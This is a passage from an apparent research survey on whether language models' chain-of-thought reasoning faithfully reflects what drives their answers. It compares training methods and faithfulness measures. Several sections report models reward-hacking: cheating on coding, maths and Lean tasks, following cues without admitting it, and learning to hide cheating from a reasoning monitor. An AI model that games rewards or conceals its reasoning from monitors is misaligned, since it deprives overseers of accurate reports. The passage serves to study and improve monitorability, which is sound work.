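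The method helped much less when the two prompts differed in something other than a cue. In this version, a language model writes a related question, and the program keeps the pairs where the task model and the simulator disagree about the answer. For example, the task model is asked whether it makes sense to stop taking a son camping because he knows how to swim, and the related question asks the same thing about a son who can't swim. The model answers no to both. In its original reasoning, it wrote only that knowing how to swim wouldn't prevent camping, and the simulator wrongly predicted that it would answer yes to the related question. After training, the model also wrote that a camper doesn't need to swim, and the simulator predicted correctly. Overall, predictions improved by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather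 than better reasoning.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue in the second prompt instead of the first, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss. A model can report the influence of something in its prompt, but it can't explain its reaction to every change someone might make to the prompt. Even among cues, the gains hardly extended to those that argue against an option.

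### Teaching admission before the reward goes wrong

In an earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) assumed that developers will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. They used edited reasoning to test whether a model could learn to admit such behaviour before it learned to gain reward from it.

Verbalization fine-tuning uses Claude 4 Sonnet to edit a model's reasoning on questions where a cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't say so. Claude starts from the reasoning that the model wrote without the cue and changes as little as possible so that it mentions the cue and gives the cued answer. Where the cue did not change the answer, the model trains on its reasoning from the prompt without the cue, which gives it examples of not mentioning cues that had no effect.

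The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in this way on two kinds of cue. They then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned its reward only by giving that answer. For comparison, they applied the same reinforcement learning to the original model and to a model that had first learned to ignore cues. The table covers the five cues that were used in the reinforcement learning but not in the fine-tuning. A case is undetected if the model followed the cue without admitting it.

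| Training before the faulty reward | Cue-driven answers that admitted it, before → after the faulty reward | Undetected cases among all answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. The model that had learned to ignore cues had the best result before the reward favoured following them and the worst afterwards, because it had also learned not to mention them. The model that admitted the cues' influence kept doing so because admission didn't reduce its reward. The rise in admissions from 43% to 94% is harder to explain, since the reward depended only on the answer. Turpin and colleagues suggest that once a model talks about cues, it can more easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly.

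The admissions also became less informative after reinforcement learning. After the earlier fine-tuning, most had named both the cued option and the one the model would otherwise have chosen. Now most resembled "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which omits what the model would have answered without the hint. CST would penalise that omission when it led the simulator to a wrong prediction. Turpin and colleagues used a judge that checked only whether the reasoning gave the cue as a significant reason. This difference may partly explain why CST did better when Hase and Potts compared the methods on GPT-OSS-120B. CST raised the balanced detection score by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5.

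### A reward without cues or labels

Both methods need to know in advance what kind of influence the model should disclose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to avoid this by rewarding reasoning for being informative about the answer in general. They had in mind a monitor, meaning a model that reads the reasoning to detect some property A of the answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If A depends only on the prompt and the answer, then

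$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = I(A; X \mid Z) + I(Y; X \mid A, Z).$$

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals. The first term on the right is the part that concerns cheating, and the second is everything else. If the reasoning reveals nothing about the answer, it reveals nothing about cheating either, so a monitor gains nothing from reading it. But even informative reasoning may not help the monitor, because it can reveal a great deal about a program, such as what kind of loop it uses, and still leave out the cheating.

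To turn this into a reward, they used the 16 attempts that GRPO collected for each question. For attempt *i*, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(y_i \mid z, x_i) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p(y_i \mid z, x_k).$$

The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own reasoning, and the second measures its average likelihood after the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.15, and the estimate is log 6, or about 1.8. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 whichever reasoning comes before it, the estimate is zero.

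This method rewards dependence of the answer on the reasoning, and any gain in disclosure is a by-product. It can miss that dependence when every attempt reaches the same answer. If a model solves 625126 + 542611 correctly 16 times, following its steps each time, the total is likely after any of the 16 pieces of reasoning, so the model gets almost no reward for having followed them. The reward detects dependence better when answers vary between attempts, as programs do.

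They tested it on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In the first, a program had to pass two visible tests, while a third, hidden test showed whether it worked. In the second, the checker for hard maths problems accepted the right answer but also any negative number. In the third, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned its reward if the translation compiled, even if it was trivial.

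With only the task reward, monitors became much less accurate on the maths and Lean tasks. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The researchers next added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to hide its cheating and resumed it. On all three tasks, the monitor became less accurate than it had been with the task reward alone, so rewarding the text of reasoning can make it less informative.

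Adding the information reward largely prevented this. The model stopped cheating on the programming task, never started cheating on the maths task, and cheated considerably less on the Lean task. On the programming and maths tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did with an ideal reward, which used the true labels to give +1 when the monitor was right and −1 when it was wrong.

Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate from 0 to 4 how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer:

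| Reward | Programming | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The middle row shows that such ratings can mislead. On programming and maths, rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made its reasoning look more complete while the monitor became easier to fool. The better evidence for the information reward is that monitors stayed accurate and models cheated less.

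A model could easily earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To encourage this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions and told it in the prompt that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of reasoning containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge found deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of cases, and they conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. The increase in copying suggests treating that conclusion with more caution, because a model can state its answer early and often without any intention that a judge would notice.

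### Three recipes for the same goal

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) broadened the range of influences to be disclosed. They built pairs of prompts in which the second prompt adds relevant evidence (such as a medical finding), a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, or an incentive to deceive. They then trained models on these pairs in three ways.

Off-policy self-distillation trains a student model on responses from a copy of itself that has private instructions to explain how it uses or rejects the added text. A language model screens the copy's responses, and the student learns through ordinary supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the good ones without seeing the private instructions. OpenAI's method of teaching models to recall safety rules also removes the instructions before fine-tuning.

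In the reinforcement learning recipe, one call to a judge model checks whether the answer shows the targeted behaviour. A separate call checks whether the reasoning gives the added text as a reason and commits to that behaviour. The two verdicts determine the reward:

| | Reasoning cites the added text and commits to the behaviour | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the targeted behaviour | +4 | −2 |
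| Answer does not show it | −2 | 0 |

On-policy self-distillation works on responses that the student writes itself. A frozen copy of the original model rereads each response and computes the probability of every next token twice, once from the ordinary prompt, $q^{\text{pub}}$, and once with the private instructions added, $q^{\text{priv}}$. The student's own probabilities then move towards the mixture

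$$(1-\alpha)\,q^{\text{pub}} + \alpha\,q^{\text{priv}}.$$

The training gives more weight to tokens where the two disagree most, because the instructions to disclose make a difference there. It counts only tokens in the reasoning, so it doesn't act directly on the answer.

Fu, Li and colleagues tested each recipe on three models, with three monitors and twelve tasks from a separate benchmark. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often the monitor detects the added text's role with how often it correctly clears answers that don't show the targeted behaviour. These are the scores averaged over the three monitors:

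| Model | Before training | Gain from off-policy self-distillation | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from on-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 45.7 | 13.6 | 20.0 | 7.3 |

The score rose in all 27 combinations of recipe, model and monitor. A stricter version, which accounts for answers the model would have given anyway, rose in 26. Some of the increases were tiny, and scores fell substantially on some individual tasks. The recipes also differed in data, tuning and compute, so the table doesn't show which is best.

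In an example about a VPN app, training improved disclosure but not behaviour. The app collects its users' data, and the prompt includes a warning to a product manager that downloads and a promotion may suffer unless the description highlights privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it had to refuse to deceive people for the sake of downloads, but then recommended advertising privacy. After training with each recipe, it still recommended privacy, but its reasoning linked the choice to the pressure for downloads. All three monitors then detected the influence four times out of four, compared with at most once before training.

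The reinforcement learning recipe may encourage deception. A model that openly deceives gets a reward of 4, and one that stays honest gets 0. If half the attempts at a prompt are openly deceptive and half are honest, GRPO makes the honest ones less likely. Both self-distillation recipes avoid this because their private instructions also cover cases where the model rejects the pressure.

### Reporting an influence and reasoning from it

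A sceptic can accept these results and still object that the model has learned to recite. In the doughnut example, the model answered no both before and after training. Training may have added a confession to an answer that the model still gets directly from the prompt. The prompt would then be a common cause of the confession and the answer, and deleting or reversing the confession would not change the answer.

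Turpin and colleagues provide some support for this objection. Without their fine-tuning, the model learned to follow the cues almost perfectly but mentioned them in only 11% of cases, so it didn't need to mention a cue to use it. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that their models can exploit such simple cues without reasoning. The fine-tuned model mentions the cue 94% of the time, but it may be following the same shortcut and only adding the mention.

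Defenders reply that recited disclosures would not be so accurate. A model that had only memorised disclosures for certain cues would have none for new cues, yet CST reached a balanced detection score of 81% on cues not used in its training, and verbalization fine-tuning raised the disclosure rate on new cues from 8% to 43%. A model that reported every cue as an influence would raise many false alarms, and one that reported cues at random would have equal false-alarm and detection rates. On SNLI, CST detected 87% of real influences while keeping false alarms below 3%. Before reinforcement learning, the model with verbalization fine-tuning correctly did not report 97% of the unfamiliar cues that hadn't influenced its answer.

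This is a good reply to the objection that the confessions are empty, but it is weaker when the reward is faulty. Turpin and colleagues averaged how often the model mentioned cues that had influenced its answer and how often it left out cues that hadn't. This score (50% is chance) rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began to mention cues almost every time. By then nearly every cue changed its answer, so most of the confessions were true, but they no longer depended much on whether the cue had influenced the answer. The new cues were also fairly similar to the old ones.

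The reply doesn't show whether the answer depends on the reasoning. A model could use internal information to report accurately which cues will move its answer, even if the written report plays no part in producing that answer. Fu, Li and colleagues state that their gains don't establish greater faithfulness, and the same caution applies to CST, whose score measures prediction. An accurate report is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a user's opinion swayed the model, but not for someone who hopes to correct the answer by correcting the reasoning.

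### When agreement becomes the reward

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for answers that agree with its reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues tried this on a model that answers questions about pictures, in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026). They call reasoning faithful when its conclusion matches the final answer, which is a weaker requirement than dependence or disclosure. Ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning made their model more accurate, but its answers increasingly failed to match its reasoning.

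The researchers then gave the reward only when the answer was right and a judge found the reasoning consistent with it. This kept the reasoning and the answer in agreement, but training collapsed when they combined it with a measure against misleading text. In that training data, up to 40% of the counting and spatial questions came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning, which was wrong half the time. The researchers hoped the model would learn to check the text against the picture. It learned to follow the correct captions and openings instead, which was an easy way to earn the full reward.

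The new reward probably strengthened the incentive to take this shortcut. Under the old reward, a model given a false opening could ignore it and still earn full marks by answering correctly. The new reward also required it to overturn the false opening in its written reasoning, which is harder. But given a correct caption, the model could repeat it in both its reasoning and its answer, and the two would agree even if the model ignored the picture.

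Pres and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining such objectives with ordinary training for helpfulness or correctness. Zhao and colleagues already required a correct answer, but the collapse still happened because some prompts contained correct answers for the model to copy.

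## What the measures of dependence detect and where they mislead

Other measures of faithfulness have gaps too, besides agreement between reasoning and answer, and supporters of different views rely on different measures. Those who think that rewarding correct answers is enough point to causal labels. Those who would block the direct path point to filler tokens and early answering, and those who train for disclosure point to a simulator's predictions. Their disagreement about methods is therefore partly about what counts as evidence.

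### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues separate three properties that people expect of faithful reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it settles the answer, which means that someone who has read X has little uncertainty left about Y:

$$H(Y \mid X) \text{ is low.}$$

It is complete if the instruction tells such a reader nothing more about the answer:

$$I(Z; Y \mid X) \approx 0.$$

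The reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer. The first two properties concern the information in the text, so an observer could in principle estimate them from transcripts, but establishing necessity requires intervening on the reasoning.

Sufficiency, necessity and completeness don't imply one another. If a model adds 625126 and 542611 straight from the question and writes out correct steps that it never uses, its reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. If a model answered every question at random, a reader could learn nothing about the answer from the instruction, so the reasoning would count as complete even though it was useless. Reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete, for example when editing either the steps or a hint they leave out changes the answer.

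Even reasoning with all three properties may not show what influenced the answer. For example, a professor's opinion can influence the answer entirely through an argument that never mentions the professor.

### Entropy, masks and gradients

Jia and colleagues propose measures that work on any task, without a specially designed hint. For sufficiency, a separate reference model *q* reads the reasoning, and they calculate how uncertain it is about the answer:

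$$H_q(Y \mid X) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x).$$

Using a separate model means that the model that wrote the reasoning doesn't also grade it. But reasoning that ends by stating the total as 1167737 will score well whatever comes before it, because the formula, unlike Yu and colleagues' sufficiency score, doesn't remove the stated answer.

For the other two properties, they run the model on the same text with different attention masks. One mask hides the instruction from the answer, which gives $p(Y \mid X)$, and the other hides the reasoning, which gives $p(Y \mid Z)$. They compare each result with the ordinary one:

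$$\text{masked direct effect} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid Z, X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid X)\big),$$

$$\text{masked necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid Z, X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid Z)\big).$$

The direct effect should be low and the necessity high. A low direct effect shows that the model can give the same answer from its reasoning when it can't read the question, but the model may still take the answer from the question when it can read both.

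The third family uses gradients, which describe how quickly a result changes when an input changes slightly. Let $L_Y$ be the model's loss on the answer and $e_t$ the embedding of token *t*. The sensitivity to that token is

$$g_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2,$$

and the two scores are the shares of the total that fall on the instruction and on the reasoning:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in Z} g_t}{\sum_t g_t} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sum_{t \in X} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

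The instruction's share should be low and the reasoning's share high. Computing these scores requires no mask, but it does require access to the model's weights. The scores also measure the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, which may differ from the effect of replacing one number with another.

### A test on two models

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using only cases where a hint had changed the answer. They used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By these judgments, it did in 89.4% of Qwen's cases and 54.3% of DeepSeek's. The entropy measure and both gradient shares also ranked Qwen as more faithful.

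Masked necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order because hiding the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than the other model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased and unreliable by itself. One possible reason is that the hint stays visible when the reasoning is masked. A model that readily follows hints would give the hinted answer with or without its reasoning, even if it normally states that it is following the hint.

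The masked direct effect has a different fault, which is that it can rise and fall with the model's certainty about its answer. It did so on a model trained to repair code, while the gradient share changed more smoothly. The effect is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes this likely. If hiding the prompt turns a 60–40 preference for one answer into a 40–60 preference, the divergence is 0.08. If it turns 99–1 into 1–99, the divergence is 4.5. The preferred answer switches both times, but the score is more than fifty times as high for the confident model. Training with reinforcement learning tends to make models confident, so comparisons before and after training are especially prone to this problem. Jia and colleagues therefore use gradients as their main measures.

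The gradient measures did well in this test, but a comparison of two models is weak support. A measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but that shows only that they differ in some way. That could be the length of their reasoning, because the formula does not correct for length. If every token had the same influence, then after a 100-token prompt, 100 tokens of reasoning would account for half of the total influence and 900 tokens would account for 90%, not counting the answer's own tokens.

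The standard of comparison is also doubtful, because the judges assessed disclosure while most of the measures concern dependence. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that did not mention a decisive hint and replaced that reasoning with dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some answers depended on reasoning that did not disclose the hint.

They also argue that a missing mention often reflects selective reporting, since a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. They drew 128 responses to each question and looked at those that followed the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 such responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was metadata or a marked answer option. But even if each response had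 only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent responses would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, while a user who sees one response would usually see none.

### What a change in accuracy leaves out

Most published results come from simpler tests that swap or damage the reasoning, and the way these tests are scored can hide much of the effect. Bao et al. and Paul et al. scored the change in accuracy. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right. Replacing its reasoning might then make 30 of the right answers wrong and 10 of the wrong answers right, and move 15 from one wrong option to another. That changes 55 answers but lowers accuracy by only 20 points.

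The problem is greatest for weak models, whose accuracy can fall only a little. Fu and colleagues' relative effect corrects for that limit but still does not count changes from one wrong option to another.

The CASE score solves this problem by counting every changed answer, but its count includes invalid answers and random changes. Experimenters can easily estimate the random changes by rerunning the model with nothing altered and counting how many answers still change.

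### When the alteration changes the model's behaviour

Neither way of scoring gives credit to a model that repairs a planted error, as GPT-4 tended to do in Paul and colleagues' tests. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study at Brown University, suggests that such repairs are common. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one number so that a line began with 611 + 30, then checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541.

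Averaged over the steps, the model gave the result that followed from the altered number 39.3% of the time. In the last step it only had to copy the total from its reasoning, yet it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one, which was probably still available from the question or earlier steps.

The researchers then let the model continue after the altered step. They labelled 60 of the continuations by hand and had a language model label all 3,072:

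| What the model did after the planted error | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed it to a wrong total | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made the error look intended, then gave the correct total | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the correct total without accounting for the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Only two of the 60 continuations were hand-labelled as following the error to the end. A test that checks only the final total would classify the other 58 as cases where the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, although the model wrote out the correction in 44 of them. Kang and colleagues warn that even an explicit correction could be a rationalisation, if the model already had the total and wrote whatever was needed to reach it.

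They also found signs that the model processes altered text differently. In one addition step, it followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. The researchers then recorded attention weights from 20 other, unaltered sums and forced the model to use them while processing the altered step. It followed the altered number 73.3% of the time with these weights, but 14.7% of the time with weights from altered sums, so imposing recorded weights doesn't by itself explain the increase.

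Another experiment altered the model's internal states instead of the text. Altering the states in layers 5 to 19 usually affected the result, but altering those in earlier or later layers usually did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, and that the model then shifts its attention away from the altered number.

If they are right, tests with altered text underestimate how much models rely on the steps that they write themselves. That would also weaken some of the evidence on training methods. Akter and colleagues' CSR, which penalises a model for keeping its answer after an edit, might raise the model's score by teaching it to stop avoiding inconsistent numbers, without changing how it uses its own unaltered steps.

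The frozen-attention result also doesn't cleanly measure ordinary dependence, because a model doesn't normally combine ordinary attention with an inconsistent number. The evidence comes from easy sums, mostly in one model, and the pattern was usually weaker in the other steps that showed it. On harder problems, a model may have fewer other ways to reach the answer.

### Ranking the measures against known causes

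To find out which measure works best, researchers need cases where they already know which reasoning is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by giving copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy receives the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

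A good measure F should give the faithful explanation, x⁺, a higher score than the unfaithful one, x⁻. Each pair earns

$$d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(x^+) > F(x^-), \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(x^+) = F(x^-), \\ 0 & \text{if } F(x^+) < F(x^-), \end{cases}$$

and the measure's diagnosticity is the average over all pairs. Random scores would give 0.5.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with the false facts placed in the prompt. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. Besides filler tokens and early answering, the researchers evaluated planting mistakes in the reasoning, paraphrasing it (which should leave the answer unchanged), and CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same words in the prompt influenced both the reasoning and the answer. They scored the tests that alter the reasoning by how far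 the probability of the top answer fell, so a drop counted even if the answer stayed the same. The last column gives how often each measure beat another on the same task and model.

| Measure | Average diagnosticity | Lowest and highest | Comparisons won, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.73 | 0.561–0.893 | 29 |
| Early answering | 0.65 | 0.435–0.859 | 18 |
| Planted mistakes | 0.54 | 0.402–0.639 | 13 |
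| CC-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.318–0.939 | 12 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.48 | 0.385–0.556 | 8 |

The filler-token measure lost only on analogies, where Zaman and Srivastava consider the results unreliable because the model often didn't adopt the false facts. It is therefore the best supported of the five measures, but the ranking is fragile. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, paraphrasing won 14 of 16 comparisons and filler tokens only 7, though many of those explanations didn't reflect the planted fact, so it is less certain which ones were faithful. Planting the false facts by changing the model's weights instead of its prompt lowered the filler-token score on fact checking from 0.828 to 0.498, although that method also worked poorly on this task. On analogies, the filler-token score was 0.934 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.218 for one with 72 billion.

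The ranking also depends on details of the scoring. An early version of the paper, which counted ties as failures, found no measure that reliably beat chance and ranked paraphrasing highest. In the final version, most measures, including filler tokens, scored near 0.5 when the scoring considered only whether the answer changed. Such yes-or-no scores may still be useful as averages over hundreds of questions, which is how the CASE paper uses them, but they provide little information about a single response.

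Small changes in how the text was damaged also affected the scores. Early answering originally kept the first third of an explanation's characters, which could leave a fragment such as "Satchel Paige profess". A model may lose confidence because the fragment is garbled, even if it didn't need the missing words. Cutting at more natural places brought the two models' scores closer together on three of the four tasks. For filler tokens, replacing the whole explanation with one set of three dots usually worked better than replacing every character.

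That improved version also shows why filler tokens may have had an advantage. Once the same three dots have replaced both explanations, the model reads identical text, so the comparison depends almost entirely on which explanation had left the model more certain of its answer. This would explain why dots, stars and dollar signs gave nearly identical scores. An explanation that contradicts a fact in the prompt will often make a model less certain, so the measure is good at detecting contradictions. But reasoning usually agrees with the prompt, and the ranking doesn't show that filler tokens can detect whether a model used such reasoning.

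### Erasing a step from the weights

All of these tests change text and leave the model's knowledge alone. If someone deletes the step that a pear is less dense than water, a model that knows the fact can recall it and give the same answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore erase the step from the model:

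1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program trains a copy of the model to make one sentence of that reasoning less likely, changing only layers that seem to store facts.
3. The altered copy answers the question without writing any reasoning.
4. The program repeats this with a new copy for each of the other sentences.

The reasoning counts as faithful if erasing at least one sentence changes the answer. For a finer score, let $p_i$ be the probability after erasing sentence *i*. The importance of that sentence is the drop

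$$p(y \mid z) - p_i(y \mid z).$$

In tests of the erasure's precision on Llama 3 8B, the target sentences became 21% to 48% less likely on average, depending on the dataset, while 96% to 98% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

Small side effects can still add up. On the dataset with the most side effects, erasures changed about 4% of the other answers. If they changed the target answer by accident at the same rate, reasoning with five sentences would pass about 20% of the time by chance, because one changed answer is enough. The finer score is less affected.

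A failure is also hard to interpret. The model may have reasoned differently from what it wrote, it may have had a second valid route to the answer, or the program may not have erased the knowledge properly. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of faithful reasoning as a lower bound. They also found that people didn't see the sentences the test identified as important as plausible explanations.

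The test shows whether the direct answer draws on the same knowledge that the reasoning describes. It doesn't measure dependence, because the altered model never reads any reasoning. A model that never uses its written reasoning to answer could pass easily if that reasoning accurately describes how it reaches its answers.

The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results for the same model. Zaman and Srivastava applied both to reasoning that had left out a decisive hint. Gemma 3 4B did relatively well on the filler-token test and badly on the unlearning test, while Llama 3.2 3B passed the unlearning test at least half the time for every task and type of hint.

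### Removing concepts inside the model

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compare a run where the model answers directly with a run where it reads its own reasoning first. (They are separate from the CASE researchers and the group that trained small transformers on arithmetic.) They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at once, and treat each feature as a concept.

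They find the concepts that are active in both runs when the model is about to answer, and subtract them from the hidden state *r* of the direct run, which gives *r′*. The score is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer:

$$\Delta p = P(y \mid r) - P(y \mid r').$$

Across five models with up to nine billion parameters, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active concepts. Removing the strongest concepts, shared or not, lowered it only slightly more than removing the shared ones. The effect varied with depth and usually peaked in the middle to late layers, so a measurement at a single layer could be misleading.

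The number and strength of shared concepts barely predicted their effect. When the overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median effect was 54%, compared with 50% by chance. Methods that only compare internal states can therefore mislead, because two runs can have much in common that doesn't affect the answer. Some concepts that did affect the answer also never appeared in the written reasoning.

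However, a high score doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. The study covers only cases where both runs give the same answer, and it measures the concepts as the model answers. The shared concepts therefore probably include the answer. Removing the concept of "B" will make B less likely even if the model chose B directly from the question both times.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) also looks inside the model, partly to avoid drawing conclusions from text unlike the model's usual input. It uses activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, to check whether the explanation and the answer have the same causes. By this measure, models with alignment training tended to give more faithful explanations. Bao and colleagues, however, concluded that such training weakens the causal structure. The two studies used different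 models and measured different things, so both findings could be correct.

### The measures side by side

Yu and colleagues' causal importance score is in the same table row as early answering. A "positive result" for the swapped question and the masked direct effect means a high score, which is undesirable.

| Measure | What the experimenter changes | What a positive result shows | Known failure |
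|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, causal importance | Cuts the reasoning short | The model had not settled on its answer before the later steps | Broken-off text can shift the answer by itself |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The model needs more than the prompt to give the same answer | Nearly any model passes if a mask also hides the question |
| Altered or swapped reasoning | Edits or replaces the steps | The answer follows text that the model did not write | Repairing an error counts as ignoring the reasoning, and the edit can change what the model attends to |
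| Swapped question | Replaces the question above the same reasoning | The question can affect the answer directly | The same reasoning may support a different answer to the new question |
| Added cue | Puts a hint in the prompt | The hint moved the answer | The hint may have acted directly or through the reasoning |
| Answer entropy | Nothing; a second model reads the reasoning | The reasoning contains enough to settle the answer | Stating the answer in the reasoning is enough |
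| Masked direct effect | Hides the prompt from the answer | The answer changes without direct access to the prompt | Scores are distorted when the model is nearly certain |
| Masked necessity | Hides the reasoning from the answer | The answer changes without the reasoning | It ranked two models the wrong way round |
| Gradient share of the reasoning | Nothing; calculates the effect of tiny changes | The answer is sensitive to the reasoning | Longer reasoning can get a larger share because of its length |
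| Unlearning | Erases a step from the weights | The direct answer uses knowledge that the reasoning describes | The model never reads the reasoning, and a failure has several explanations |
| Concept removal | Removes internal features that both runs share | The shared features support the answer | The features may include the answer itself |

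## Whether gains carry over to other cues, tasks and measures

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on the same kinds of question, cue and measure that they used in training. A higher score could therefore mean either that the model has learned a general habit, such as following its reasoning or reporting what influenced it, or that it has learned to do well on one test. Testing the model on kinds of question, cue or measure left out of training helps distinguish these two possibilities.

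### New cues and new subjects

Training for disclosure carries over well to cues that resemble the training cues. After Counterfactual Simulation Training, GPT-OSS-120B had a balanced detection score of 81% on cues not used in training. Those cues were weaker, changing 16% of its answers on MMLU compared with 35% for the training cues. Hase and Potts found that about 4% of its answers differed between two runs of the same question without any cue. Some of the changes they attributed to cues were therefore probably due to chance, and there was no cue influence to disclose in those cases.

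The gains also carried over to new subjects. Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, only on MMLU questions with cues, and then measured the same score on other datasets:

| Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as in training | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| School science (ARC) | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| Everyday ethics | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 24.7% | 71.8% |

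All these results concern cues that argue for an answer. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-235B was trained on four cues that argue against one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. It reached a perfect score on the training questions, but on new questions with the same four cues its score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The experiment did not test whether training on one kind of cue carries over to the other.

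Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly. Every question had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and a model with a general habit of reporting what influenced its answer should have handled both kinds of evidence. The failure suggests that the model learned something closer to the wording of particular cues.

They trained some models to admit when they had deferred to a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and others to state the principle behind their judgement on more general questions, such as whether a boy who can't swim should go camping. Neither kind of training helped with the other task.

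Jia and colleagues' test was stricter because their training contained no hints. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths, once in the ordinary way and once with the CoT gradient, which lets the model learn only from the reasoning positions. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The two models were about equally accurate without hints and followed the wrong hints about equally often.

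They differed in how visible the hints were. As ordinary training went on, responses that followed a hint became less likely to acknowledge it, or even to include its value in the reasoning. With the CoT gradient, the value appeared in about 90% of such responses, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed stable. The stable rate is the better evidence because, as in the arithmetic experiment, including the value doesn't by itself show disclosure. The method therefore prevented a decline in disclosure but didn't increase it. Still, this model can't have memorised a way of confessing to hints, so the result is better evidence of a general habit than a high score on cues that resemble the training cues. The test covered one method, one model and one subject.

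### New tasks

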